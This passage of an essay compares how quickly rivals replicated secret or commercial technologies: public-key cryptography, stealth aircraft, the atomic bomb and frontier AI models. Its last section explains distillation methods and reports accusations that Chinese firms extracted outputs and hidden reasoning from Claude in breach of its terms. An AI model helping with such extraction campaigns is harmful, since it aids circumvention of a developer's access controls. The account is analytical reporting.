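| Encryption using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Key exchange | autumn 1974 | November 1976 | about 2 years |

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking organisation, knew of the British work and acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had had no access to classified material. In October 1976 an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memorandum assessing the damage. He concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer", according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*.

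Britain's lead over other governments can have lasted no longer than the gaps in the table, because foreign codebreakers could read the American papers as soon as they appeared. They might also have found the methods earlier and kept them secret, and we would be unlikely to know if they had. In internal lectures from 1981, the NSA complained that decades of research had turned up virtually no unclassified Soviet statement about the security of Soviet communications.

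The rediscovery was quick partly because it required very little equipment. A competent mathematician can reproduce Cocks's method from his note, which fits on a page or two, whereas a firm that knows how a cooled turbine blade works may still need decades to make a good one. Secrecy could protect such a discovery only until someone else made it independently.

Commercial demand for encryption gave outsiders a reason to work on the problem that GCHQ had already solved. The NSA lectures describe a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970, when American companies began to see a market for electronic encryption. Banks worried about computer fraud, and oil companies wanted to protect industrial secrets. Hellman said he had entered the field because he could see computers and communications merging. Nobody was yet selling a public-key product that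 he could examine.

### American attempts to restrict cryptography

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at a conference at Cornell University in October. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman gave the students' talks while they stood beside him on the stage, and none of them was prosecuted (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

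By then it was probably too late to contain the ideas. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and the inventors had offered a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope, an offer that drew 7,000 requests.

Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote his letter, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, modelled on the one for atomic energy. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls, and the bill did not pass. Inman then persuaded researchers to voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

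The NSA also used secrecy orders of the kind Gross studied. A reader's comment below Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes the agency's account of a speech scrambler that Carl Nicolai had tried to patent. The NSA's research and communications security directorates both thought an order was unjustified, and one official noted that the techniques were already public. Inman requested the order anyway, to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai protested and later obtained his patent. The NSA also failed to block a patent application from George Davida. In its 1981 lectures, the agency admitted that its own people were "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists", and gave patent secrecy for trivial devices as an example.

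The NSA had more influence over research funding and standards. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, and had approved the one that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal history, the application's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". When Adleman applied in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the results would be classified, and eventually received the foundation's money. The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a conventional cipher for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which left an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try than the original 64.

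Export controls could hold back products even when the theory was public. The COCOM rules that hampered Soviet computer purchases also covered cipher machines. A British list from 1976, quoted in the same reader, exempted simple devices that gave only privacy, which gave manufacturers a reason to make weak products they could sell anywhere. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser American controls, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

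### What became of the two versions

GCHQ made little use of its discovery. It looked into building equipment and preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons, but worried that an impostor could pose as the receiver. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), Williamson apologised for a long delay and said he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure. He believed that existing technology was adequate, but estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Cocks later thought that 1970s technology had not been good enough.

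Products based on the published work were also slow to arrive. Cocks dates experimental hardware to about 1980 and commercial products to about 1985. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and the web company Netscape introduced SSL, a system for secure connections, in 1994. Mass use came with the internet, nearly two decades after publication. Even then, according to Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, software developers could not freely include RSA in their products until its American patent expired in September 2000.

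If GCHQ had published in 1973, people might therefore have started using public-key cryptography only slightly earlier, since they would still have had to wait for faster computers and a reason to encrypt. The secrecy probably slowed further invention more than it slowed adoption. Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis how to solve the impostor problem. In 1978 Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle published a scheme based on the knapsack problem, a type of number puzzle. Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated this scheme, which Shamir broke in 1982. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed using elliptic curves, which allow much shorter keys. Other researchers found ways to attack careless uses of RSA, and designers learned to avoid those mistakes. Williamson had wanted to know whether his method was safe, and a large community trying to break such methods was better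 placed to find out than a few cleared colleagues.

The British and American versions differed in more than secrecy. The academics had far more colleagues and faced problems in civilian computing that GCHQ did not have to solve. Ellis seems to have accepted that the academics had done more with the idea. According to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), he told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did".

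Publication also did less damage than the NSA had feared. In 1979 one of its mathematicians, Robert Kibler, predicted that wider knowledge of cryptography would erode the agency's technical advantage. Inman later recalled that foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect American companies.

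GCHQ kept its own part secret for another two decades. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented non-secret encryption, Ellis replied that Diffie had done that. Ellis wrote a history of the work in 1987, explaining that cryptographers reveal such secrets only when secrecy can bring no further benefit. GCHQ released the history in December 1997, a few weeks after he died. By then the methods had been in print for about twenty years, and the disclosure changed little except the record of who had found them first.

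## Stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb

The United States classified both the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, and neither had a civilian market. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. China's first stealth fighter entered service 34 years after America's first stealth aircraft. Secrecy alone cannot explain why stealth aircraft took so much longer to replicate.

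### The first stealth aircraft

By the early 1970s American aircraft seemed to have little chance against Soviet radar-guided air defences, which had destroyed many of them over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Peter Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, describes the response. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft to a tenth. That distance, R, depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, which measures how large it appears on radar:

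R ∝ σ^(1/4)

To cut the detection range R to a tenth, the designers had to cut the radar cross-section σ to a ten-thousandth. A radar that could detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 kilometres would detect the new one at 20. This makes stealth hard to imitate, because an imitator who cut σ to a hundredth would have an aircraft that was still detectable at 63 kilometres.

Coatings that absorb radar waves helped hide an aircraft, but its shape mattered more. The shapes that best avoided radar often flew badly, so a computer had to correct the aircraft's movements faster than a pilot could. Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, 20 months after the company received the contract.

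| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue | United States | 1977 | prototype only |
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 |
| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2017 |

The lag depends on which American aircraft it is measured from. From the F-117 to the J-20, it is 34 years, but the F-117 was a slow attack aircraft and the J-20 is a supersonic fighter, so China could perhaps have matched the F-117 sooner if it had wanted one. From the F-22 to the J-20, it is only 12 years, which understates the lag if the J-20 was the worse aircraft when it entered service. Russia took three years longer than China by either measure. All three countries keep their aircraft's radar cross-sections secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

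### Soviet theory and American aircraft

Some of the physics behind stealth came from the Soviet Union. Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to fill gaps in the theory of how objects scatter radar waves and published it openly in Russian. The US Air Force had it translated, and American designers, especially those at Northrop, recognised it as a breakthrough. Ufimtsev himself was reading unclassified American papers on the subject.

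Soviet engineers therefore had the theory first and in their own language, but the Americans built the aircraft. Westwick attributes this to what the United States had built up since the 1950s, namely sensitive ranges for measuring radar reflections, computer programs for predicting them, and more than a decade of work on computerised flight controls. The Soviet Union probably also had less reason to try, because stealth was meant to counter dense radar defences and the Soviet Union itself had the densest.

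Designers still needed a factory that could build their designs. The properties of many radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Kelly Johnson founded the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret development division. He said the Soviets could not have copied his earlier SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

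The existence of the stealth programme did not stay secret for long. It began at the lowest level of classification, and by 1975 the Soviets had learned of it from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The Pentagon moved it to the highest level in 1976 and acknowledged it in 1980. It did not tell even Britain about the F-117 until late 1985, and disclosed the aircraft publicly only in November 1988, five years after it entered service.

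Secrecy did better at hiding how well the aircraft worked. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of Northrop's B-2 bomber ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the formula above, radar would detect the bomber almost 50 times farther away at the highest estimate than at the lowest, so the estimates were of little use to a Soviet analyst.

### Why the Soviet bomb took only four years

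The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Soviet spying is the best-known explanation for how soon the second test followed, and it is often credited with saving one to two years (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

The spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages of material, by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 they sent a summary of the British MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first saw its contents. In March 1943 Moscow learned that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Ord puts the usual delay between a breakthrough and its leak at two months to two years.

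The higher estimate, two years, comes from the historian Richard Rhodes. It rests mainly on the Soviets having heard about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the United States made it public. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, expected his scientists to talk once they dispersed after the war, so he commissioned a public account to separate what they could discuss from what they could be prosecuted for revealing. The account, known as the Smyth Report, came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium isotopes, but left out implosion.

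The Smyth Report was of little use to the Soviets, except to confirm what their agents had told them. But an attempt to censor it did help them. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The Americans removed that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem. If the spies had failed, the report would have been far more useful to them, so we can't simply add the time saved by spying to the time saved by publication.

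Knowing that a bomb was possible also mattered, because a government that started too small or too early could spend a fortune and get nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its project in 1942, after learning that Britain, Germany and the United States were all working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. Once the United States had used the weapon, no classification rule could have hidden from the Soviets that a bomb was possible. Secrecy had already given them a clue before then, when they noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing.

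But none of this help made the Soviets faster than the Americans. The United States committed itself fully in September 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later. At its peak the project employed about one in a thousand Americans. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. After Stalin's government expanded it in August 1945, it took another four years to build a bomb, even with much of the American design. It was also short of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. According to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, uranium found in defeated Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The lower estimate of the time saved by all Soviet spying is also about a year.

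Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with permission, yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The most likely reason is that the Soviet government gave its bomb project higher priority and assigned more people to it.

### Other Cold War races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six such races in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The gaps are those between the first superpower to succeed and the second:

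| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
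| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The Soviet fusion bomb has two dates because most of the energy in the 1953 test came from fission. Ord, who reuses part of Bostrom's table, notes that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The 36 months evidently end with that test.

A country can't copy a rocket in four months, so the shortest gaps must come from programmes that were already running in parallel, as with the Soviet and American navigation satellites. The table also leaves out technologies that only one superpower wanted at the time, such as stealth, which would have been a clear exception. Countries with fewer resources or a later start took much longer. France tested a fission bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, 15 and 19 years after the United States, though the basic design had become steadily less secret.

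Bostrom also describes how China kept silk making secret for thousands of years. China imposed the death penalty on anyone who revealed the method or exported silkworms or their eggs, and the Romans never learned how to make silk. Making silk required the silkworms as well as the instructions, so border guards could help keep the secret.

### Complexity as a barrier to copying

Political scientists have often assumed that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by copying. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that this was true a century ago but no longer is, because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of computer code and the F-22 on 1.7 million. At 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which Gilli and Gilli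 call a relatively small error rate in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), the F-22's code would start out with about 10,000 defects.

They argue that copying is quicker and cheaper than inventing only if the imitator's industry can use what it learns and the knowledge is of a kind that can be transferred.

The first condition was easier to meet when weapons and civilian goods came from similar factories. Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business during the First World War. Modern weapons need specialised machines, test sites and staff, and must be built to tiny tolerances. Three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In one of the Gillis' examples, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine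 propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. It later bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.

Much of the knowledge needed to build stealth aircraft is now tacit: people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across large organisations. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a fraction of how to build it.

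The United States has had the same problem repeating its own work. When it needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it had few records of how it had made the original in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million, even though nobody was keeping the process secret from the people trying to repeat it.

### The Dreadnought and the J-20

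Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. The first is Germany, which had to respond to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose speed and long-range guns made all earlier battleships obsolete.

Germany was not well prepared to match the *Dreadnought*. Until 1876 it had bought most of its warships from Britain. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared the cost of bigger ships and had obstructed research on turbines. German designers knew about the new type of battleship from 1903 but continued with obsolete designs until late 1905. Still, Germany caught up within three to five years. By 1911 its companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners, and six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, about 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German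 shells hit.

China had much more help in imitating the F-22. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers gained access to about 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had come down in Serbia in 1999, hired engineers from Western aerospace organisations and built Russian fighters under licence.

Yet when the J-20 entered service in 2017, it was apparently inferior to the F-22. Its small forward wings made it easier to detect from the front, and other features on its sides and rear reflected radar. China evidently found military engines no easier to build than civil ones. It had spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 had Russian engines.

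The evidence on the J-20's electronics is much thinner. The Gillis rely on Chinese press reports of trouble with the flight-control software, and infer that the more difficult radar software must have problems too. They also put China's cost advantage at only 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote ($100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent.

Besides complexity, the two cases differ in commercial access and development times. A British company set up a turbine factory in Germany, and the German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own, but nobody sold China an F-22 or its main parts. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to service. China therefore saved little time by imitating, as the Gillis say, but its 20 years partly reflect how long any country now takes to develop an advanced fighter.

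Even so, China stole a great many documents about the F-22 and still struggled, which is good evidence that keeping them secret was not the aircraft's main protection.

### The reply and other criticism

The Gillis had criticised Horowitz, among other scholars, quoting him as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that closer ties with the commercial sector could make military technology "increasingly 'lootable.'" He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and the Gillis replied (*Correspondence*, 2019).

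Horowitz and the Gillis disagree less than they seem to, because Horowitz was describing particular technologies, while the Gillis were writing about whole weapons that perform as well as the original. A country could copy a radar or a missile quickly and still need decades to combine such parts into an equally good fighter. Cheap commercial parts would help it much more with copying the components than with combining them. They might also make it unnecessary to match the fighter, if missiles or drones could do the same job.

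Another critic, Robert Farley, observed that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that being second might mean comparatively little. That depends on the opponent, since the second-best stealth aircraft would not be enough against F-22s but could be decisive against a neighbour that has none.

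The Center for a New American Security was less sure that the American lead would last. It warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviets had never managed to do (CNAS, 2019).

### What China had fielded by 2026

China has since solved some of the problems the Gillis described. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, and by 2025 outside analysts estimated that China had more than 200 J-20s, a larger fleet than the American F-22 fleet. China unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and two new tailless designs appeared in flight over Chinese cities the next month. In September 2025 China showed the naval version of the J-35A taking off from its newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*.

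This is evidence that complexity could not keep China out of the field for good, but the Gillis had not claimed that it could. They wrote that China was not destined to fail, only that it could not catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost. China needed about 20 years to put its first stealth fighter into service, and several more to fit it with its own engines, which is consistent with their claim.

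It is harder to say whether China's current aircraft equal the F-22. The Gillis warned in 2018 that the outer shape of a modern weapon reveals little about its performance, because photographs don't show its sensors and software. For the same reason, the look of a new Chinese aircraft is poor evidence either way on whether the gap has closed.

The number of weapons each side has may now matter more than the remaining difference in quality. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) argue that America's ability to deter China is shrinking rapidly because the United States and its allies cannot build and maintain advanced weapons quickly enough or in large enough quantities, not because of a failure to innovate. If this is right, the United States could keep its lead in technology and still lose much of the military advantage that lead was supposed to provide.

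### How much classification contributed

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union also give a rough idea of how long secrecy could have delayed its atomic bomb. If the Soviet Union would have needed another one or two years without its agents, airtight secrecy would have stretched the lag from four years to five or six. The secrecy the United States actually had must have gained it less time. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years obtaining uranium and building an industry to process it.

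The effect of secrecy is harder to isolate for stealth aircraft, but the dates help. China began work on its stealth fighter in the late 1990s, about 15 years after the F-117 entered service. During that time its experience of building combat aircraft was mostly limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it could have done little with the F-117's blueprints. China then took about 20 years to develop the J-20, and had access to stolen American designs for the second half of that period. Russia had much more experience with fighters, but far less money after the Soviet Union collapsed. Classification may have added some years to either country's lag, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

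Military secrecy probably slowed copying most by restricting whom engineers could work for. Gordon Teal could leave Bell Labs and help Texas Instruments make transistors, but an engineer with a security clearance cannot legally take the design of the F-22 to a Chinese company. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly through the people who have it, so keeping them from working for a rival may protect a complex weapon better than guarding its blueprints.

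Rivals can also end a country's lead by finding a defence against its technology, and secrecy about performance makes that harder. F-117s attacked Baghdad in January 1991, some 16 years after the Soviets had learned of the stealth programme, and Iraq shot none down during the war. It is unclear how much secrecy contributed to this, because the aircraft would have been hard to detect even if Iraq had known its exact radar cross-section.

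Secrecy affected the speed of the American programme too. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, and says it separated the designers from the workers who built the aircraft. On the F-117, however, secrecy kept auditors and most of Congress away, and Lockheed went from contract to first flight in 31 months.

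## Frontier AI on sale: how fast use and imitation have spread

A customer of a frontier AI model receives only its outputs, such as text, code or images. The developer keeps the weights, the training data, the training methods and the records of failed experiments. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning.

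The open question is how much a rival gains from distillation, which needs only those outputs.

### The spread of use

Since 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In August 2025, nearly three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, about 55 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. The economists compare this with about 20 percent for personal computers three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and about 30 percent for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

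AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet had spread first. A family in 1984 had to spend a good deal of money on a computer, while most of ChatGPT's first users already owned a phone or laptop with an internet connection and paid nothing. The 55 percent also includes occasional users.

American firms moved more slowly. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. The two surveys ask different questions, but the gap in speed is what we would expect from Horowitz's theory. An employee can open an app without asking anyone, while a firm has to decide which data the model can access, who checks its output and which jobs change.

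Use also differs widely between countries. Microsoft estimated that about one in six people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Among working-age people, the share was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States, so the country that makes most of the leading models was not among the heaviest users. Use has grown in the year since these estimates, but even by then AI had spread far faster than personal computers, which took 14 years to reach the average country.

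### How far behind the imitators are

Researchers who want to date imitation usually compare the best closed models, which customers can only query, with the best open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this in days. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale, and calculated

lag = date the open weights came out − first date a public closed model scored as high

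Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. The other releases for which Raschka gives a figure were further behind:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
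| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on the date chosen.

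Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer first had a working model, which is when replication lag should start. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 internally for three months before selling it, Moonshot was about five months behind rather than two. Release dates can make the lag look too long, too. According to The Next Web, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and held back the weights for another 12 days, so it had matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days of that model's release.

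On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was about three months.

The uncertainty in these scores is large compared with the gap between open and closed models. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind OpenAI's GPT-5, the first closed model to reach that level, while at the top it matched the best model on sale. This comparison overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because other models' ranges also extend further above their scores than below them, and the errors are probably correlated. Even so, a change from three months to four is weak evidence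 that the gap has grown.

The gap also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers are unlikely to have trained their models for the furniture test, so it may be a fairer measure of general ability than the well-known benchmarks they compete on.

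Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long a task would take a human. The length of task that closed models complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months, so being 4.4 months ahead means handling tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

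Some claims that the gap has collapsed rest on test scores, a weaker measure than the delay in days. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by abandoning safety rules to win a race, because leads in AI vanish within months. Abiri cites Stanford University's finding that the American lead over China on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. But because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, a follower will close the gap in points once the leader nears the maximum, even if it gets there a year later. The delay for the open-weight releases in the table has shown no steady trend since 2024.

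None of these figures measures Chinese models alone, since Amazon and Meta have also published model weights and Alibaba sells some of its strongest models only through an API. On Raschka's index, however, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American open model.

### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. A typical project has five steps:

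1. The developer collects questions that exercise a skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, or check the last line of a calculation.
4. It trains the student to give the saved answers to the same questions.
5. It tests the student on new questions and collects more examples where the student is still weak.

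In the fourth step, the developer adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th question and yᵢₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of one) of the teacher's answer. The term p_θ is the probability the student gives to that token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

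A company that distils its own model can do better, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. It can then minimise, at each position,

Σᵥ q(v) log [ q(v) / p_θ(v) ]

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_θ(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher was torn between "car", at 60 percent, and "vehicle", at 35 percent. The company can teach the student both probabilities at once, while a customer who sees only the word "car" would have to ask many times to discover them.

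The teacher can also score answers that the student writes. The student produces several answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This form of reinforcement learning lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which imitation alone does not.

A few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer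 once and use it repeatedly.

### What a set of answers costs

Suppose that a rival buys 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens
32,000 million × $15 per million = $480,000

If the answers contain long programs and average 10,000 tokens, they cost $4 million at $25 per million tokens. Abiri puts the training cost of American models comparable to DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $100 million. The answers would therefore cost between 0.5 and 4 percent as much as a training run of that period, and probably a smaller share of a run today.

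That does not mean a rival can have a frontier model for half a million dollars, because the student has to be a capable model before it can learn much from the answers. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (each number in the weights) that the model uses. For a student that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, one pass through the 32 billion tokens takes

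6 × 32 billion × 32 billion ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, nearly a thousand times as many. A rival that buys a large set of answers still has to do almost all of the computing itself. The answers mainly save it the work of finding out which behaviour to train for and getting good examples, which might otherwise require many experts and failed experiments.

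### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms of service. It does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures for each:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
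| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | using software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using software tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, but its requests may have been disproportionately useful. It used some to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and others to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is the kind of text that developers tend to withhold. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

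MiniMax's behaviour is the clearest evidence that sale helped. Anthropic was watching the campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted the new model's answers, and it could not have got them if Anthropic had kept the model for its own staff.

Anthropic concluded that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But it counted requests and did not measure how much the rival models improved. Measuring that would require comparing a model trained on the American models' answers with the same model trained without them, which only the Chinese companies could do. Anthropic also competes with these companies and, in the same article, defended limits on selling them chips.

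On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

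The NSA, CISA and FBI list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates conflict. The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, a month after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, after that period. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published. But Claude 3.7 could not have helped train the original R1, which caused the alarm in Washington, though the older OpenAI models on the list could have.

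The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. By the calculation above, the answers probably cost a modest amount, so if the figure misleads, it is more likely because it leaves out staff, hardware and earlier experiments. The research that made the answers possible cost far more than the answers themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already paid for it.

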